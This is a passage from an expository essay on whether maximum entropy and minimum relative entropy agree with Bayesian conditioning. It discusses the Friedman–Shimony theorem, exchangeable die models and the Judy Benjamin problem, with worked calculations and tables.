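Caticha and Giffin claim to have achieved it. They treat observed data as a constraint on the joint distribution of the data $x$ and the unknown quantity $\theta$, namely that all the probability must lie on the value of $x$ that was actually observed. Minimising relative entropy under that constraint gives Bayes's rule, and replacing the certainty about $x$ with a distribution over its possible values gives Jeffrey's rule. In their later paper, Giffin and Caticha add a constraint on the expected value of some function $f(\theta)$ and obtain

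$$p(\theta) = \frac{1}{Z}\,q(\theta|x)\,e^{-\lambda f(\theta)} ,$$

which is the conditioned prior multiplied by the familiar exponential factor. The multiplier $\lambda$ depends on the observed data, because the expected value has to hold after one has taken the data into account. Without the extra constraint, $\lambda$ is zero and only Bayes's rule remains.

These derivations are mathematically sound, but they give little new support for conditioning because the method already assumes it. Caticha requires that information about one set of outcomes should not change probabilities conditional on another, non-overlapping set. Caticha points out that this requirement implies conditioning as a special case, and describes the method as designed to include it. *Unification of Maximum Entropy and Bayesian Inference via Plausible Reasoning*, which criticised Shore and Johnson's subset independence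 on the same grounds, instead derives both rules, along with maximum likelihood, from a modified version of Jaynes's axioms of plausible reasoning.

The claim that the entropic method goes beyond Bayes's rule depends on problems like the engineer's, and that example is less clear than Giffin and Caticha suggest. Their formula treats all the tosses as governed by one set of probabilities, $\theta$. If $\theta$ describes a single die, the factory's average does not have to hold for it. If $\theta$ is the average over all the factory's dice, then a two is exactly twice as likely as a five under $\theta$, not just in expectation. Conditioning can handle that information by first assuming that the ratio is close to two, then taking the limit as the margin shrinks to zero.

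Seidenfeld accepts that minimum relative entropy agrees with conditioning when the new information is an event in the outcome space, but denies that they agree for constraints in general. Conditioning gives no answer for a constraint on an expected value unless a larger outcome space can turn the constraint into an event, which is a separate problem. Williams's proof that the two agree on events therefore rules out a contradiction where both methods apply, but provides no evidence that minimum relative entropy is correct where conditioning does not apply.

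Uffink (1996) traces the disagreement to the earlier choice of a *constraint rule*, which turns data into constraints. The usual rule sets expected values equal to observed averages. Uffink finds Jaynes's argument for it unsatisfactory, and shows that other rules lead to very different probabilities and that the choice of rule is crucial to whether maximum entropy conflicts with conditioning. Seidenfeld's die example supports this view. Someone who has records of many past rolls and learns that the latest roll was odd could use the average of the odd rolls instead of the average of all rolls. If the odd rolls averaged 3, maximum entropy would give one, three and five a probability of 1/3 each, as conditioning does.

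## Can an expected value be treated as evidence?

A Bayesian can condition on an expected score of 4.5 only if the outcome space is large enough to make it an event. Such a space might include possible facts about the die or the results of other throws. Before choosing one, the Bayesian has to decide what "the expected score is 4.5" means.

An expected score of 4.5 for a die might be a fact about the die, an average of recorded throws, or an expert's opinion. If the die is loaded so that its long-run average is 4.5, anyone who knows this, and nothing special about the next throw, should expect 4.5 from it. If 4.5 is the average of some recorded throws, the expected score on the next throw could be lower, since a fair die sometimes produces a high average by luck. If 4.5 is an expert's opinion, someone who trusts the expert completely will also expect 4.5, but will not know which of the many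 distributions with that expected score the expert holds.

### The length of the record

Jaynes's die problem concerns a record of past throws. The usual constraint rule, which Uffink (1996) criticised in *The constraint rule of the maximum entropy principle*, does not depend on the number of throws. Under this rule, an average of 5 gives a six a probability of 0.478 whether the average comes from one throw or a million.

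Porta Mana (2009), in *On the relation between plausibility logic and the maximum-entropy principle*, examined short records of throws and distinguished between predicting a throw in the record and predicting a new one. If a single throw averages 5, it must have been a five, but maximum entropy gives that face a probability of only 0.255. Two throws that average 5 add up to ten, so neither can have been a one, two or three, but maximum entropy gives those faces a total probability of 0.13. For a new throw, the maximum-entropy probabilities are consistent with the record, but one five is poor evidence that the next throw has an almost even chance of being a six. The method also gives probabilities when the reported average is impossible. A single throw cannot average 3.5, yet that average leads to 1/6 for each face.

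A defender could add the missing facts as further constraints, for example that two throws averaging 5 cannot include a one. Porta Mana accepts this, but replies that conditioning on the total rules out the impossible faces without anyone having to notice the problem first.

These cases don't refute Jaynes's own calculation, since he specified a very large number of throws, but they show that the rule needs some account of how many throws are enough. Cheeseman and Stutz, in a paper also called *Generalized Maximum Entropy*, say that Jaynes's approach treats averages from finite samples as exact, ignoring their uncertainty.

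One alternative is to require only that the expected score lie within two standard errors of the observed average. For 100 throws averaging 4.5, with a standard deviation of 1.5, this allows anything from 4.2 to 4.8. Maximum entropy then selects the distribution with an expected score of 4.2, the permitted value closest to 3.5, and the probability of a six falls from 0.347 to 0.284. With 10,000 throws the range is ten times narrower and the answer is close to Jaynes's. This rule accounts for the sample size, but the choice of two standard errors is arbitrary, and the answer lies at the edge of the range.

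Foley and Scharfenaker (2024), in *Bayesian Inference and the Principle of Maximum Entropy*, use constraints to shape the prior and Bayes's theorem to incorporate observations, much as Jaynes did, but they also let a constraint hold only within some tolerance. Under this division, a recorded average seems to count as an observation, so the principle would not apply to the die problem.

### The Friedman–Shimony theorem

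Suppose the news does fix the expected score, because it concerns the die itself or comes from a trusted expert. In 1971 Kenneth Friedman and Abner Shimony asked what a person must have believed beforehand for the maximum-entropy answers to be conditional probabilities.

Let $e$ be the expected score that the news will give, and let $w(e)$ be the probability, before the news arrives, that it will give that value. Without news, the person gives each face a probability of 1/6. After the news, face $i$ has the probability

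$$p_i(e) = \frac{r^i}{r + r^2 + \dots + r^6},$$

where the ratio $r$ depends on $e$ and equals 1 only when $e = 3.5$. If these are conditional probabilities, the laws of probability require the present probability of each face to be the weighted average of its possible later values:

$$\frac16 = \sum_e w(e)\,p_i(e) \quad \text{for every face } i .$$

(An integral replaces the sum if $e$ can take a continuous range of values.)

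The probability of a three or a four simplifies to

$$p_3(e) + p_4(e) = \frac{1}{r^{-2} + 1 + r^2} .$$

This is 1/3 when $r = 1$. For any other ratio, $r^2 + r^{-2}$ is greater than 2, so the probability is less than 1/3. It is zero if the expected score is exactly 1 or 6. The average of this probability over the possible news must be 1/3, since the person now gives each of the two faces 1/6. No possible value exceeds 1/3, so the values below 1/3 must have total probability zero. The person must therefore be certain beforehand that the expected score will be 3.5.

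Shimony (1973), in *Comment on the Interpretation of Inductive Probabilities*, gives a proof that works for any three or more distinct scores. The original proof assumed that one outcome has a score equal to the average, which is not true of a die. The new proof uses the fact that $r^i$ is strictly convex in $i$ unless $r = 1$, so its graph always bends upwards. A weighted average of such functions also bends upwards, and therefore cannot have the same value at three different points, let alone equal 1/6 at all six faces.

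For example, suppose someone knows they will be told that a die's expected score is either 2.5 or 4.5, and thinks the two equally likely. Averaging the two maximum-entropy answers gives probabilities of 0.201, 0.159, 0.140, 0.140, 0.159 and 0.201 for the faces one to six. The expected score is 3.5, the same as for someone who knows nothing about the die, but that person would give every face the same probability.

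If this person nevertheless starts with 1/6 for each face, a bookmaker can exploit the difference. They think 33.3 pence is a fair price for a ticket that pays a pound on a three or a four, so they buy one. Whichever news arrives, they will value the ticket at only 28.0 pence and sell it back at that price, losing about 5 pence. Even someone who distrusts betting arguments should find it odd to hold a probability today while knowing that tomorrow's news can only lower it.

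Friedman (1973), in *Replies to Tribus and Motroni and to Gage and Hestenes*, raises the same objection using a system with seven energy levels. Learning the expected energy can never raise the probability of the middle level and will almost always lower it, which for a Bayesian means that the level's prior probability was too high.

### Early replies

Tribus and Motroni (1972), in *Comments on the Paper "Jaynes's Maximum Entropy Prescription and Probability Theory"*, replied that there was no inconsistency. For a die, the statement "the expected score is 3.5" leads to the same distribution as "I have no reason to choose one score over another", and they concluded that the two statements are equivalent.

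Friedman answered that they are equivalent only for someone who already accepts Jaynes's principle. The difference shows in how people would respond to new throws. Suppose one person has seen records of a million throws that averaged 3.5, with every face equally common, and another knows nothing about the die. Both give a six a probability of 1/6. If the next twenty throws are all sixes, the first person should hardly raise this probability, while the second should raise it a great deal.

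In a second reply, Gage and Hestenes pointed out that equal probabilities imply an expected score of 3.5 and concluded that the person should be certain of this value. Friedman accepted the calculation but not the conclusion. The prior is tentative, so the person can expect 3.5 now and still think it likely that later evidence will change the expectation. If they were certain of the value, it is unclear how any evidence could change the expectation.

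Friedman also considered news that gives a range for the expected value, which is perhaps the form it should take, since no finite amount of evidence can establish that an expected value is exactly 4.5. Maximum entropy selects equal probabilities if the range includes 3.5. Otherwise it selects the maximum-entropy distribution whose expected value is the end of the range nearest to 3.5. The theorem again implies that the person must be certain that every range they might hear will include 3.5, so the news never changes their probabilities.

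One can avoid the theorem by denying that the answers are conditional probabilities. On this view the constraint is part of the statement of the problem, so it has no prior probability and there is nothing to average. This is consistent, and reasonable when nobody anticipated that kind of news. It is much less reasonable for someone who is waiting for a report on a die and has opinions about what it will contain, because those opinions are the weights $w(e)$.

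### Hobson's defence and the centre of mass

In 1972 the physicist Arthur Hobson accepted the theorem's conclusion. Like Jaynes in 1968, he applied maximum entropy to whole sequences of throws, which makes the throws independent. The average of a long sequence is then almost certain to be close to 3.5. Hobson defended this certainty by saying that predictions from incomplete data, even those with probability 1, are "only the best predictions possible on the basis of the given data." Someone who learns that the die is weighted has new data and should make a new prediction.

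Shimony replied that someone who knows only that the die is a cube with the usual spots does not know where its centre of mass is. It could be anywhere inside, and if it is displaced towards one face, the opposite face will come up more often. Nearly every position therefore gives a long-run average other than 3.5. Being certain that the average is 3.5 requires giving all those positions a total probability of zero, which conflicts with Jaynes's own demand that people acknowledge their ignorance.

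Hobson's theorem requires that the data do not link one throw to another. Shimony observed that using the same die throughout is a link, because any weighting of the die affects every throw. Hobson could drop the die example and keep the theorem for data with no information about how the trials are related. But, as in the kangaroo example, a lack of information about a link is not evidence that the trials are unlinked.

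This side of the argument seems stronger. Hobson is right that a prediction with probability 1 can fail, but someone who gives every sequence equal probability cannot learn from the failure. Myrvold raised the same objection to the worst-case argument. Shimony notes that only one of the inductive methods studied by the philosopher Rudolf Carnap gives every sequence equal probability, and Carnap rejected it.

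### Skyrms's sequences

In *Maximum entropy inference as a special case of conditionalization* (1985), Brian Skyrms tried to turn the constraint into an event by enlarging the outcome space, drawing on results of the mathematician Per Martin-Löf. Yu sets out the construction for a die with an expected score of 5. The outcome space is the set of all $6^N$ sequences of $N$ throws, all equally probable. "The expected score is 5" becomes the event that the average score in the sequence is very close to 5. By the conditional limit theorem, the probability of each face on a given throw, conditional on this event, approaches its maximum-entropy value as $N$ grows.

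The Friedman–Shimony result follows here from the law of large numbers, because nearly all of the sequences have averages close to 3.5. In this outcome space, the probability that 100 throws total exactly 500 is about $1.2 \times 10^{-20}$. Someone who gives all the sequences equal weight cannot infer from such a total that the die is loaded. But suppose that someone had given a probability of one in a billion to a die loaded according to the maximum-entropy formula for a mean of 5, and otherwise thought the die fair. After hearing that 100 throws totalled 500, they should think the loaded die about 2.7 billion times as probable as the fair one.

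The construction also depends on which throw one wants to predict. As the argument from counting sequences showed, the average of the first hundred throws is irrelevant to the next if all sequences have equal weight. A comment on the forum post *Putting in the Numbers* describes a procedure for which the maximum-entropy answer would be correct. One rolls many batches, keeps only those with the stated average, and looks at the rolls in a kept batch. Jaynes's question does not fit this procedure because it is about the next throw of a particular die.

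The problem remains if the sequence is endless. The long-run average does not depend on the first throw, so one can approximate "the long-run average is 5" by requiring either throws 1 to $N$ or throws 2 to $N+1$ to average 5, and letting $N$ grow. Under the first requirement, the probability that throw 1 is a six approaches 0.478. Under the second, it is exactly 1/6, because throw 1 is independent of the later throws. A long-run average of 5 has probability zero when every throw is fair, so Bayes's rule does not determine which answer is right.

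### Does every enlarged space have the same problem?

One of Yu's two defences of Skyrms is that probability 1 in an infinite space is not absolute certainty, so the person has not ruled out hearing that the expected score is 5. If they do hear it, they can still condition on the sequences that fit. This only partly answers the charge of dogmatism, because the result of conditioning on an event of probability zero depends on how one approaches the event.

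Yu also gives a more general defence. Any enlarged space that makes the news an event also gives it a prior probability. The initial probabilities of the faces, the rule for responding to news, and the expectations about what the news will be therefore constrain each other, so fixing any two restricts the third. Yu argues that if this is an objection to maximum entropy, it is an objection to every way of enlarging the space, and Bayesians would have to admit that they cannot deal with such news at all.

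The general point is correct, but some restrictions are much more severe than others. Yu mentions another enlarged space, whose possibilities are all the ways the die could be biased, weighted uniformly. Each face still has an initial probability of 1/6, but the die's expected score now has a standard deviation of 0.65 and a 1/120 probability of being at least 5. In Skyrms's space, the probability that 100 throws average at least 5 is about $2.5 \times 10^{-20}$, and it shrinks towards zero as the number of throws grows.

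Yu also considers an arbitrary rule that puts all the probability on the two whole numbers closest to the expected score. This rule also restricts expectations, and Yu thinks the restriction differs only in degree from the one Friedman and Shimony found. But the rule is compatible with a person who thinks each whole number from 1 to 6 is equally likely to be reported, whereas maximum entropy is compatible only with a person who expects to learn nothing.

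Critics might ask for expectations that treat every possible expected score as equally likely. Yu replies that they would have to give up either the equal probabilities for the faces or the maximum-entropy answers, and that they might need a separate formula for news about the variance. The first consequence will not trouble the critics, who recommend giving up the maximum-entropy answers. A separate formula is needed only by someone who insists on equal probabilities for every kind of news, because a person who starts with one distribution over the possible biases can condition it on the expected score, the variance or the whole record.

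### Exchangeable models

Such a person's prior for the sequence of throws is exchangeable, so by Seidenfeld's 1986 result it cannot reproduce Jaynes's answers for the next throw for all the averages that the record might have. Matching his answer for a single average is trivial. Someone certain from the start that a six has probability 0.347, and so on for the other faces, will give Jaynes's answer after an average of 4.5, but will give the same answer after every other average.

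The step from average to expected value is enough to cause the failure, whatever one does about entropy. Let $S$ be the total of $N$ past throws, $v$ the variance of a single throw, and $c$ the covariance of any two throws, which measures how far they tend to be high or low together. In an exchangeable model $v$ and $c$ are the same throughout, so the covariance between the next throw and $S$ is $Nc$. If the expected score on the next throw equals $S/N$ for every possible total, this covariance must also equal

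$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(S)}{N} = v + (N-1)\,c .$$

Setting $Nc$ equal to this gives $c = v$. The throws are then perfectly correlated, so every throw shows the same face as the first and no record could average 4.5.

Jaynes's prior for an unknown probability of success predicts the observed frequency exactly, but only because it is improper. For proper priors, equating the expected value with the average can only be approximately right. The approximation usually improves as the record grows, at a rate that depends on what the person believed at the start.

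### A die of unknown bias

Porta Mana calculated how this works for dice, using several exchangeable models. The simplest gives equal weight to every possible bias. If $N$ throws have averaged $a$, the expected score on the next throw is

$$\frac{Na + 21}{N + 6},$$

as if the record also contained one extra throw of each face. The table gives the probabilities for a new throw when the average is 5. The row for a very long record is the centre of the set of biases with an expected score of 5.

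| Throws in the record | one | two | three | four | five | six | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.143 | 0.143 | 0.143 | 0.143 | 0.286 | 0.143 | 3.71 |
| 2 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.188 | 0.250 | 0.188 | 3.88 |
| 6 | 0.092 | 0.100 | 0.117 | 0.150 | 0.242 | 0.300 | 4.25 |
| Very many | 0.040 | 0.050 | 0.067 | 0.100 | 0.200 | 0.543 | 5 |
| Maximum entropy, any number | 0.021 | 0.039 | 0.072 | 0.136 | 0.255 | 0.478 | 5 |

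After one throw, which came up five, the model assigns the highest probability to five and equal probabilities to the other faces. As the number of recorded throws grows, the high faces become more probable and the expected score approaches 5.

The Bayesian answers for short records have higher Shannon entropy than the maximum-entropy answer, at 1.75 after one throw compared with 1.37. This does not contradict the principle, because the Bayesian answers do not have an expected score of 5. But it means that someone who wants to claim no more than they know should examine the constraint carefully before maximising entropy.

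Equal weight for every bias is a poor description of what most people believe about dice. Porta Mana thinks it hard to make a die far from fair, and prefers a prior concentrated around equal probabilities. One of the models has this property. It gives a bias $p$ a weight proportional to

$$\frac{L!}{(Lp_1)!\,(Lp_2)!\cdots(Lp_6)!},$$

which for large $L$ is roughly $e^{L H(p)}$, so biases with high entropy have more weight. After six sixes in a row, the model with $L = 50$ gives the next throw a probability of 0.25 of being a six. Equal weight for every bias gives 0.58, and maximum entropy gives 1. Porta Mana finds 0.25 the most reasonable, and admits that such judgements are partly a matter of taste.

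In this model, Jaynes's answer is approximately right when $L$ is large and the record is much longer than $L$. The average then fixes the die's expected score almost exactly. Among the biases with that expected score, the weight $e^{L H(p)}$ concentrates probability near the one with the most entropy, so the probabilities for the next throw are close to Jaynes's. If the record is much shorter than $L$, they stay close to 1/6. So $L$ indicates roughly how many throws the person needs before the maximum-entropy answer becomes a good approximation.

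Porta Mana concludes that when the information consists of observations, Bayes's rule with a suitable prior makes the principle unnecessary, although the principle may be a convenient shortcut. The prior still has to be chosen, however, and this one has entropy built into it. A person with different beliefs about how dice are biased would approach a different limit, as the table shows for someone who gives every bias equal weight.

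A hierarchical model keeps more of Jaynes's method. One can start with equally probable sequences of throws and then specify how likely each long-run average is, as Brewer did for a hundred unknown quantities. Given the long-run average, the probabilities for a throw are the maximum-entropy ones. After a long record that averages 4.5, the probabilities for the next throw will be close to Jaynes's answer, but after a short record they will still reflect the initial uncertainty about the long-run average.

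The Friedman–Shimony theorem does not rule out this model, because the faces no longer start with equal probabilities. If long-run averages of 2.5, 3.5 and 4.5 are equally likely, one and six each have a starting probability of 0.190, and three and four each have 0.149. Someone who knew nothing about dice would have no reason to think one and six more likely than the other faces.

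## The Judy Benjamin problem

Someone who conditions on a die's expected score needs opinions about what the news might have been. The same is true of someone who conditions on news about the probability of one thing given another. Such news is the subject of the best-known counterexample to minimum relative entropy. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen, who had earlier written sympathetically about the principle, presented the counterexample in *A Problem for Relative Information Minimizers in Probability Kinematics* (1981), using a case simple enough for readers to compare the principle's answer with their own.

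The case continues the story of the film *Private Benjamin*. Judy Benjamin and her patrol, who belong to the Blue Army in a war game, are lost. The area is divided into Blue and Red territory, each with a Headquarters area and a Second Company area. Judy gives each of the four areas a probability of 1/4. She radios a duty officer, who does not know whether she is in Red territory but tells her that, if she is, the probability is 3/4 that she is in the Red Headquarters area. Then the radio fails. What probability should Judy now give to being in Blue territory?

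### The calculation

The officer's statement fixes an expected value, like the constraints on the die. The quantity equals 1 in the Red Headquarters area, 0 in the Red Second Company area and 3/4 anywhere in Blue territory. Its expected value is 3/4 exactly when Judy's probabilities agree with the officer's statement. This constraint allows any probability for Blue, so the principle is needed to determine one.

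The chain rule makes the choice easy to calculate. Let $b$ be the new probability of Blue. Nothing requires a change within Blue territory. Within Red territory the proportions must move from (1/2, 1/2) to (3/4, 1/4), which has a relative entropy of

$$d = \tfrac34 \ln\frac{3/4}{1/2} + \tfrac14 \ln\frac{1/4}{1/2} = 0.131 .$$

The total relative entropy from Judy's prior is therefore

$$b\ln\frac{b}{1/2} + (1-b)\ln\frac{1-b}{1/2} + (1-b)\,d .$$

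Setting the derivative to zero gives $\ln\frac{b}{1-b} = d$. The odds on Blue are then $e^{0.131}$, or 1.140 to 1, and $b = 0.533$. The remaining probability of 0.467 splits three to one, so the Red Headquarters area has 0.351 and the Red Second Company area has 0.117.

The probability of Blue rises because the last term is the new probability of Red multiplied by the relative entropy between Judy's new and old distributions within Red. Moving a little probability from Red to Blue reduces this term and hardly changes the sum of the other two, which is at its minimum when $b = 1/2$. The total relative entropy is 0.0654 if Blue stays at 1/2, compared with 0.0633 at the minimum.

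The same reasoning applies to any odds the officer might report. If $q$ is the reported probability of the Headquarters area given Red, then $d = \ln 2 - H(q, 1-q)$, which is zero only when $q = 1/2$.

| Reported odds, Headquarters to Second Company | Blue | Red Headquarters | Red Second Company |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| 3 to 1 | 0.533 | 0.351 | 0.117 |
| 7 to 1 | 0.578 | 0.369 | 0.053 |
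| 99 to 1 | 0.654 | 0.342 | 0.003 |
| Second Company area excluded | 0.667 | 0.333 | 0 |

Odds of 1 to 3 also raise the probability of Blue to 0.533, with the probabilities of the two Red areas swapped. Van Fraassen remarked that the danger of being in the enemy's headquarters area seemed to be causing Judy "to indulge in wishful thinking".

### The objection

The case against the entropic answer has three premises:

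1. The officer's statement concerns only where Judy is if she is in Red territory.
2. Such a statement is no evidence about whether she is in Red territory.
3. Information that is no evidence about a proposition should not change its probability.

It follows that the probability of Blue should stay at 1/2, with 3/8 for the Red Headquarters area and 1/8 for the Red Second Company area. *Probability Update* (Grove and Halpern, 1997) reports that van Fraassen put the question to many seminar and conference audiences, and that people overwhelmingly gave this answer.

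The table suggests a further objection, which does not depend on the second premise. Suppose Judy knows that the officer is about to report odds of three to one, but not which Red area the odds will favour. Either report will raise her probability of Blue to 0.533, so it is hard to see why she should wait for the report before raising it. If she does wait, a bookmaker can exploit her, as with news about the die. He can buy from her, for 50 pence, a ticket that pays a pound if she is in Blue territory, and sell it back to her for 53.3 pence after the report. She then loses 3.3 pence whichever territory she is in.

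Teddy Seidenfeld made this precise in 1986 with a result that strengthens the Friedman–Shimony theorem about expected values. Let $\beta$ be Judy's prior probability of Blue, which need not be 1/2, and let $d$ be the relative entropy of the reported proportions within Red from her own. The calculation above then gives the new probability

$$b = \frac{\beta}{\beta + (1-\beta)\,e^{-d}} .$$

This is never below $\beta$, and it equals $\beta$ only when $d = 0$. By the same averaging argument as for the die, the new values can be conditional probabilities only if Judy was certain that the officer would report exactly the odds she already accepted. This holds however the outcome space is enlarged.

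As with the die, a defender can reply that Judy had no expectations about the call, which is plausible for a lost soldier with a failing radio. But the principle still systematically tends to favour the territory that the officer did not describe.

### When the officer rules out an area

P. M. Williams found a difficulty with the second premise, though it looks obvious. If the officer reports that the probability of the Headquarters area given Red is 1, the report seems to mean that Judy is not in the Red Second Company area. Conditioning on this raises her probability for Blue from 1/2 to (1/2)/(3/4) = 2/3, which is also the limit of the entropic answers as the reported probability approaches 1. If the probability of Blue should be 2/3 in this case and should vary continuously with the reported odds, it cannot stay at 1/2 in all the others. Van Fraassen thought this might begin to supply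 the further justification the principle needed, and he later required every acceptable rule to agree with conditioning in the extreme cases.

Bovens (2010), in *Judy Benjamin is a Sleeping Beauty*, compared the extreme case with the Sleeping Beauty problem, in which experimenters wake a woman once if a coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and she cannot remember any earlier waking. Bovens argued that the two problems have the same structure and the same answer, a probability of 1/3 for Red and for heads. Bovens and Ferreira (2010), in *Monty Hall drives a wedge between Judy Benjamin and the Sleeping Beauty*, rejected this argument because a person who is told something also learns that they were told it and not something else they might have heard.

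Suppose the officer knows where Judy is and has decided to name one Red area where she is not. If she is in the Red Headquarters area, the officer has to name the Second Company area. If she is in Blue territory, the officer tosses a coin. The probability that she is in Blue territory and hears "not in the Second Company area" is 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. The probability that she is in the Red Headquarters area and hears it is also 1/4, so the probability of Blue stays at 1/2. If Judy had instead asked whether she was in the Red Second Company area, an honest "no" would have been certain in both cases, and the probability of Blue would have risen to 2/3.

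The reported odds of three to one can also come from different kinds of evidence. Suppose that the officer's evidence is three times as probable if Judy is in the Red Headquarters area as if she is in the Red Second Company area, and $L$ times as probable if she is in Blue territory. Bayes's rule then gives Blue the probability

$$\frac{\tfrac12 L}{\tfrac12 L + \tfrac14 \times 3 + \tfrac14 \times 1} = \frac{L}{L+2} .$$

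If a sentry saw a flare over the Red Headquarters area, and a flare there was three times as probable if Judy was there as if she was anywhere else, then $L = 1$ and the probability of Blue falls to 1/3. If a search party looked through the Red Second Company area and found nobody, and it had a two-thirds chance of finding her if she was there, then $L = 3$ and the probability of Blue rises to 0.6. With $L = 2$, the probability of Blue stays at 1/2. The entropic answer corresponds to $L = 3^{3/4} \approx 2.28$, a value that no ordinary account of the evidence produces.

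The search party also explains why the rise is foreseeable. Judy can expect Blue to become more probable if the search fails, because the search might have succeeded, which would have reduced Blue's probability to zero. In van Fraassen's story the officer says it is not known whether Judy has strayed, and we would expect an officer with evidence about this to mention it. So 1/2 is the natural answer to the story as told, though not to every report of the same odds.

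### Conditioning on what headquarters believes

Grove and Halpern reach the answer 1/2 by conditioning, which requires a fact to condition on. The officer's statement cannot describe Judy's own beliefs, because before the call her probability of being in the Headquarters area given Red was 1/2. Van Fraassen treated the statement as an instruction to adopt certain beliefs, whereas Grove and Halpern treat it as a true report of what headquarters believes. They enlarge the outcome space to include the beliefs headquarters might hold, so that they can condition on this report.

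These beliefs consist of four probabilities, one for each area, that add up to 1. Judy starts by giving equal weight to every such set of four numbers. Under this prior, the probability that headquarters gives to Blue is independent of how headquarters divides the rest between the two Red areas. Learning the division therefore leaves the expected value of headquarters' probability for Blue at 1/2. Judy trusts headquarters, in the sense that her own probability for each area is the expected value of the probability that headquarters gives it, so her probability for Blue stays at 1/2 whatever odds she hears.

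The result holds even for a reported probability of 1. Grove and Halpern take such a report to mean that headquarters puts the probability of Judy being in the Second Company area, given that she is in Red, within some tiny margin of zero. Learning this is different from learning that she is not there. This blocks Williams's argument, but it implies a sharp difference between near-certainty and certainty.

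Grove and Halpern acknowledge that other assumptions could give other answers. They assume that headquarters would have sent a message of the same form whatever it believed, and "equal weight" depends on which numbers describe a set of beliefs. The answer also depends on how the margin of error is defined. Suppose Judy learned that the probability headquarters gives to the Red Headquarters area was within a tiny fixed amount of three times the probability it gives to the Red Second Company area. This condition is easier to meet when both probabilities are small, so it favours Blue, and the same prior gives Blue 2/3. The officer quoted a conditional probability, so it is more natural to apply the margin to that, as Grove and Halpern do. Their prior builds in the intuition that opinions about whether Judy is in Red are separate from opinions about where in Red she would be, so their answer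 cannot persuade someone who denies this.

Grünwald and Halpern (2002), in a paper also called *Updating Probabilities*, ask when it is safe to leave out such details. They contrast a *naive space*, which lists only the possible states of the world, with a *sophisticated space*, which also lists what one might hear in each state. Conditioning in the naive space gives the right answer exactly when the message was equally probable in every state compatible with it. The officer who answers Judy's question satisfies this condition, but the one who tosses a coin does not. The condition always holds if no state is compatible with more than one possible message.

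A similar condition exists for Jeffrey's rule, but Grünwald and Halpern prove that none exists for minimum relative entropy in general. They consider two reports, each giving new probabilities for the same two overlapping events. Unless Jeffrey's rule could handle both reports, minimum relative entropy cannot agree with conditioning in the sophisticated space for both, whatever probabilities the reports have. With more than two reports, agreement is possible, but only in isolated cases.

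They do identify an important exception. When the constraint is the average of many observed outcomes, the conditional limit theorem implies that the entropic answer is close to the sophisticated one. The exception does not cover Judy's news, because it is an opinion about her own position.

### Counting lost patrols

Vasudevan defends the entropic answer in *Entropy and Insufficient Reason* (2020). Yu groups this defence with Skyrms's use of long sequences, applied here to a ratio between two outcomes instead of an average.

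Suppose 1,000 patrols are lost, each equally likely to be in any of the four areas, and exactly three times as many are in the Red Headquarters area as in the Red Second Company area. There could be 500 in Blue territory, 375 in the Red Headquarters area and 125 in the Red Second Company area, but a split of 532, 351 and 117 is about nine times as probable. Patrols equally likely to enter either Red area will seldom split three to one, but this is less improbable when fewer patrols are in Red. The uneven split is therefore evidence that more of them are in Blue.

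This explanation shows that the rise in the probability of Blue need not be wishful thinking, but it works only if the uneven split is a coincidence. If the main path through Red territory leads to the Headquarters area, one would expect a three-to-one split however many patrols strayed, so the split is no evidence of how many did. Someone who treats the split as a coincidence must also have been nearly certain, before the call, that the odds would be close to even, as Seidenfeld's result requires.

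Vasudevan accepts the entropic answer on the charitable assumption that the officer's report "leaves out no relevant information", as quoted in McCutcheon's *Vasudevan on Judy Benjamin* (2019). Judy can then treat the odds as all there is to know, without looking for a path or a search party behind them. But the same assumption seems to support the other side equally well, since an officer who left out nothing relevant would have mentioned any reason to think she was safely in Blue territory. McCutcheon analyses Vasudevan's example alongside a new one that supports leaving the probability of Blue at 1/2.

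Lukits also defends the entropic answer in *The principle of maximum entropy and a problem in probability kinematics* (2014), arguing that its opponents misuse assumptions of independence. *Regression to the mean and Judy Benjamin* takes an intermediate position. It prefers van Fraassen's approach over keeping the probability of Blue fixed, but finds that his approach violates *reflection*, the principle that a person's present probabilities should match the ones they expect to hold later. The foreseeable rise in Blue's probability violates this principle.

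### Learning an "if"

The officer's statement is a conditional, a sentence of the form "if A, then C", so the problem is part of the wider question of how to learn from conditionals. The philosopher Richard Bradley proposed a rule called *Adams conditioning*, which McNamara (2024) explains in a course handout. The rule leaves the probabilities of outcomes where A is false unchanged. It multiplies the probabilities of outcomes where A and C are both true by the ratio of the new to the old probability of C given A, and the probabilities of outcomes where A is true and C is false by the corresponding ratio for "not C". For Judy, the ratios are 1.5 for the Red Headquarters area and 0.5 for the Red Second Company area, so their probabilities become 3/8 and 1/8, and Blue stays at 1/2.

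Douven and Romeijn (2009), in *A new resolution of the Judy Benjamin problem*, recommend this rule for cases where a conditional seems irrelevant to the truth of its "if" clause. They note that it is a special case of Jeffrey's rule, with new probabilities of 1/2, 3/8 and 1/8 for Blue and the two Red areas. The rule takes the second premise of the objection as an input. The calculation is then trivial, and the whole dispute is about whether Judy is entitled to that input.

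Douven and Romeijn support the premise with an example of an extreme conditional. Sarah and her sister Marian plan to have drinks on a hotel terrace, and Sarah thinks they can go inside if it rains. Marian discovers that a wedding party will occupy the inside area if it rains, so she tells Sarah that if it rains, they cannot have their drinks. Suppose Sarah gave rain a probability of 0.3, and drinks a probability of 0.9 if it rained. If she merely conditions on "it will not both rain and be possible to have drinks", her probability of rain falls to 0.03/0.73, or 0.04, but a wedding party's plans are no reason to become so confident that it will stay dry.

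Eva, Hartmann and Rafiee Rad (2019), in *Learning From Conditionals*, reply that Sarah also learns that something will keep them from sitting inside, which she regards as independent of the weather. If she conditions on both facts, the probability of rain stays at 0.3. This treatment is convincing, and it makes Sarah's case similar to Judy's, since in both the right answer depends on why the speaker was able to say what they said.

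For less extreme conditionals, Eva and colleagues compare several measures of how far beliefs move. All of them are f-divergences, the large class that includes relative entropy, and all agree with Jeffrey's rule where it applies. They give Judy different answers:

| Quantity minimised | Blue after odds of 3 to 1 | Blue as the odds grow without limit |
|---|---|---|
| $D(q\Vert p)$ | 0.500 | 0.500 |
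| Hellinger distance, $\sum_i(\sqrt{p_i}-\sqrt{q_i})^2$ | 0.517 | 0.667 |
| $D(p\Vert q)$ | 0.533 | 0.667 |
| Chi-squared, $\sum_i (p_i-q_i)^2/q_i$ | 0.556 | 0.667 |

Minimising $D(q\|p)$ leaves the probability of Blue unchanged. The chain rule for this divergence weights the change within Red by the *old* probability of Red, so moving probability to Blue does not reduce that term.

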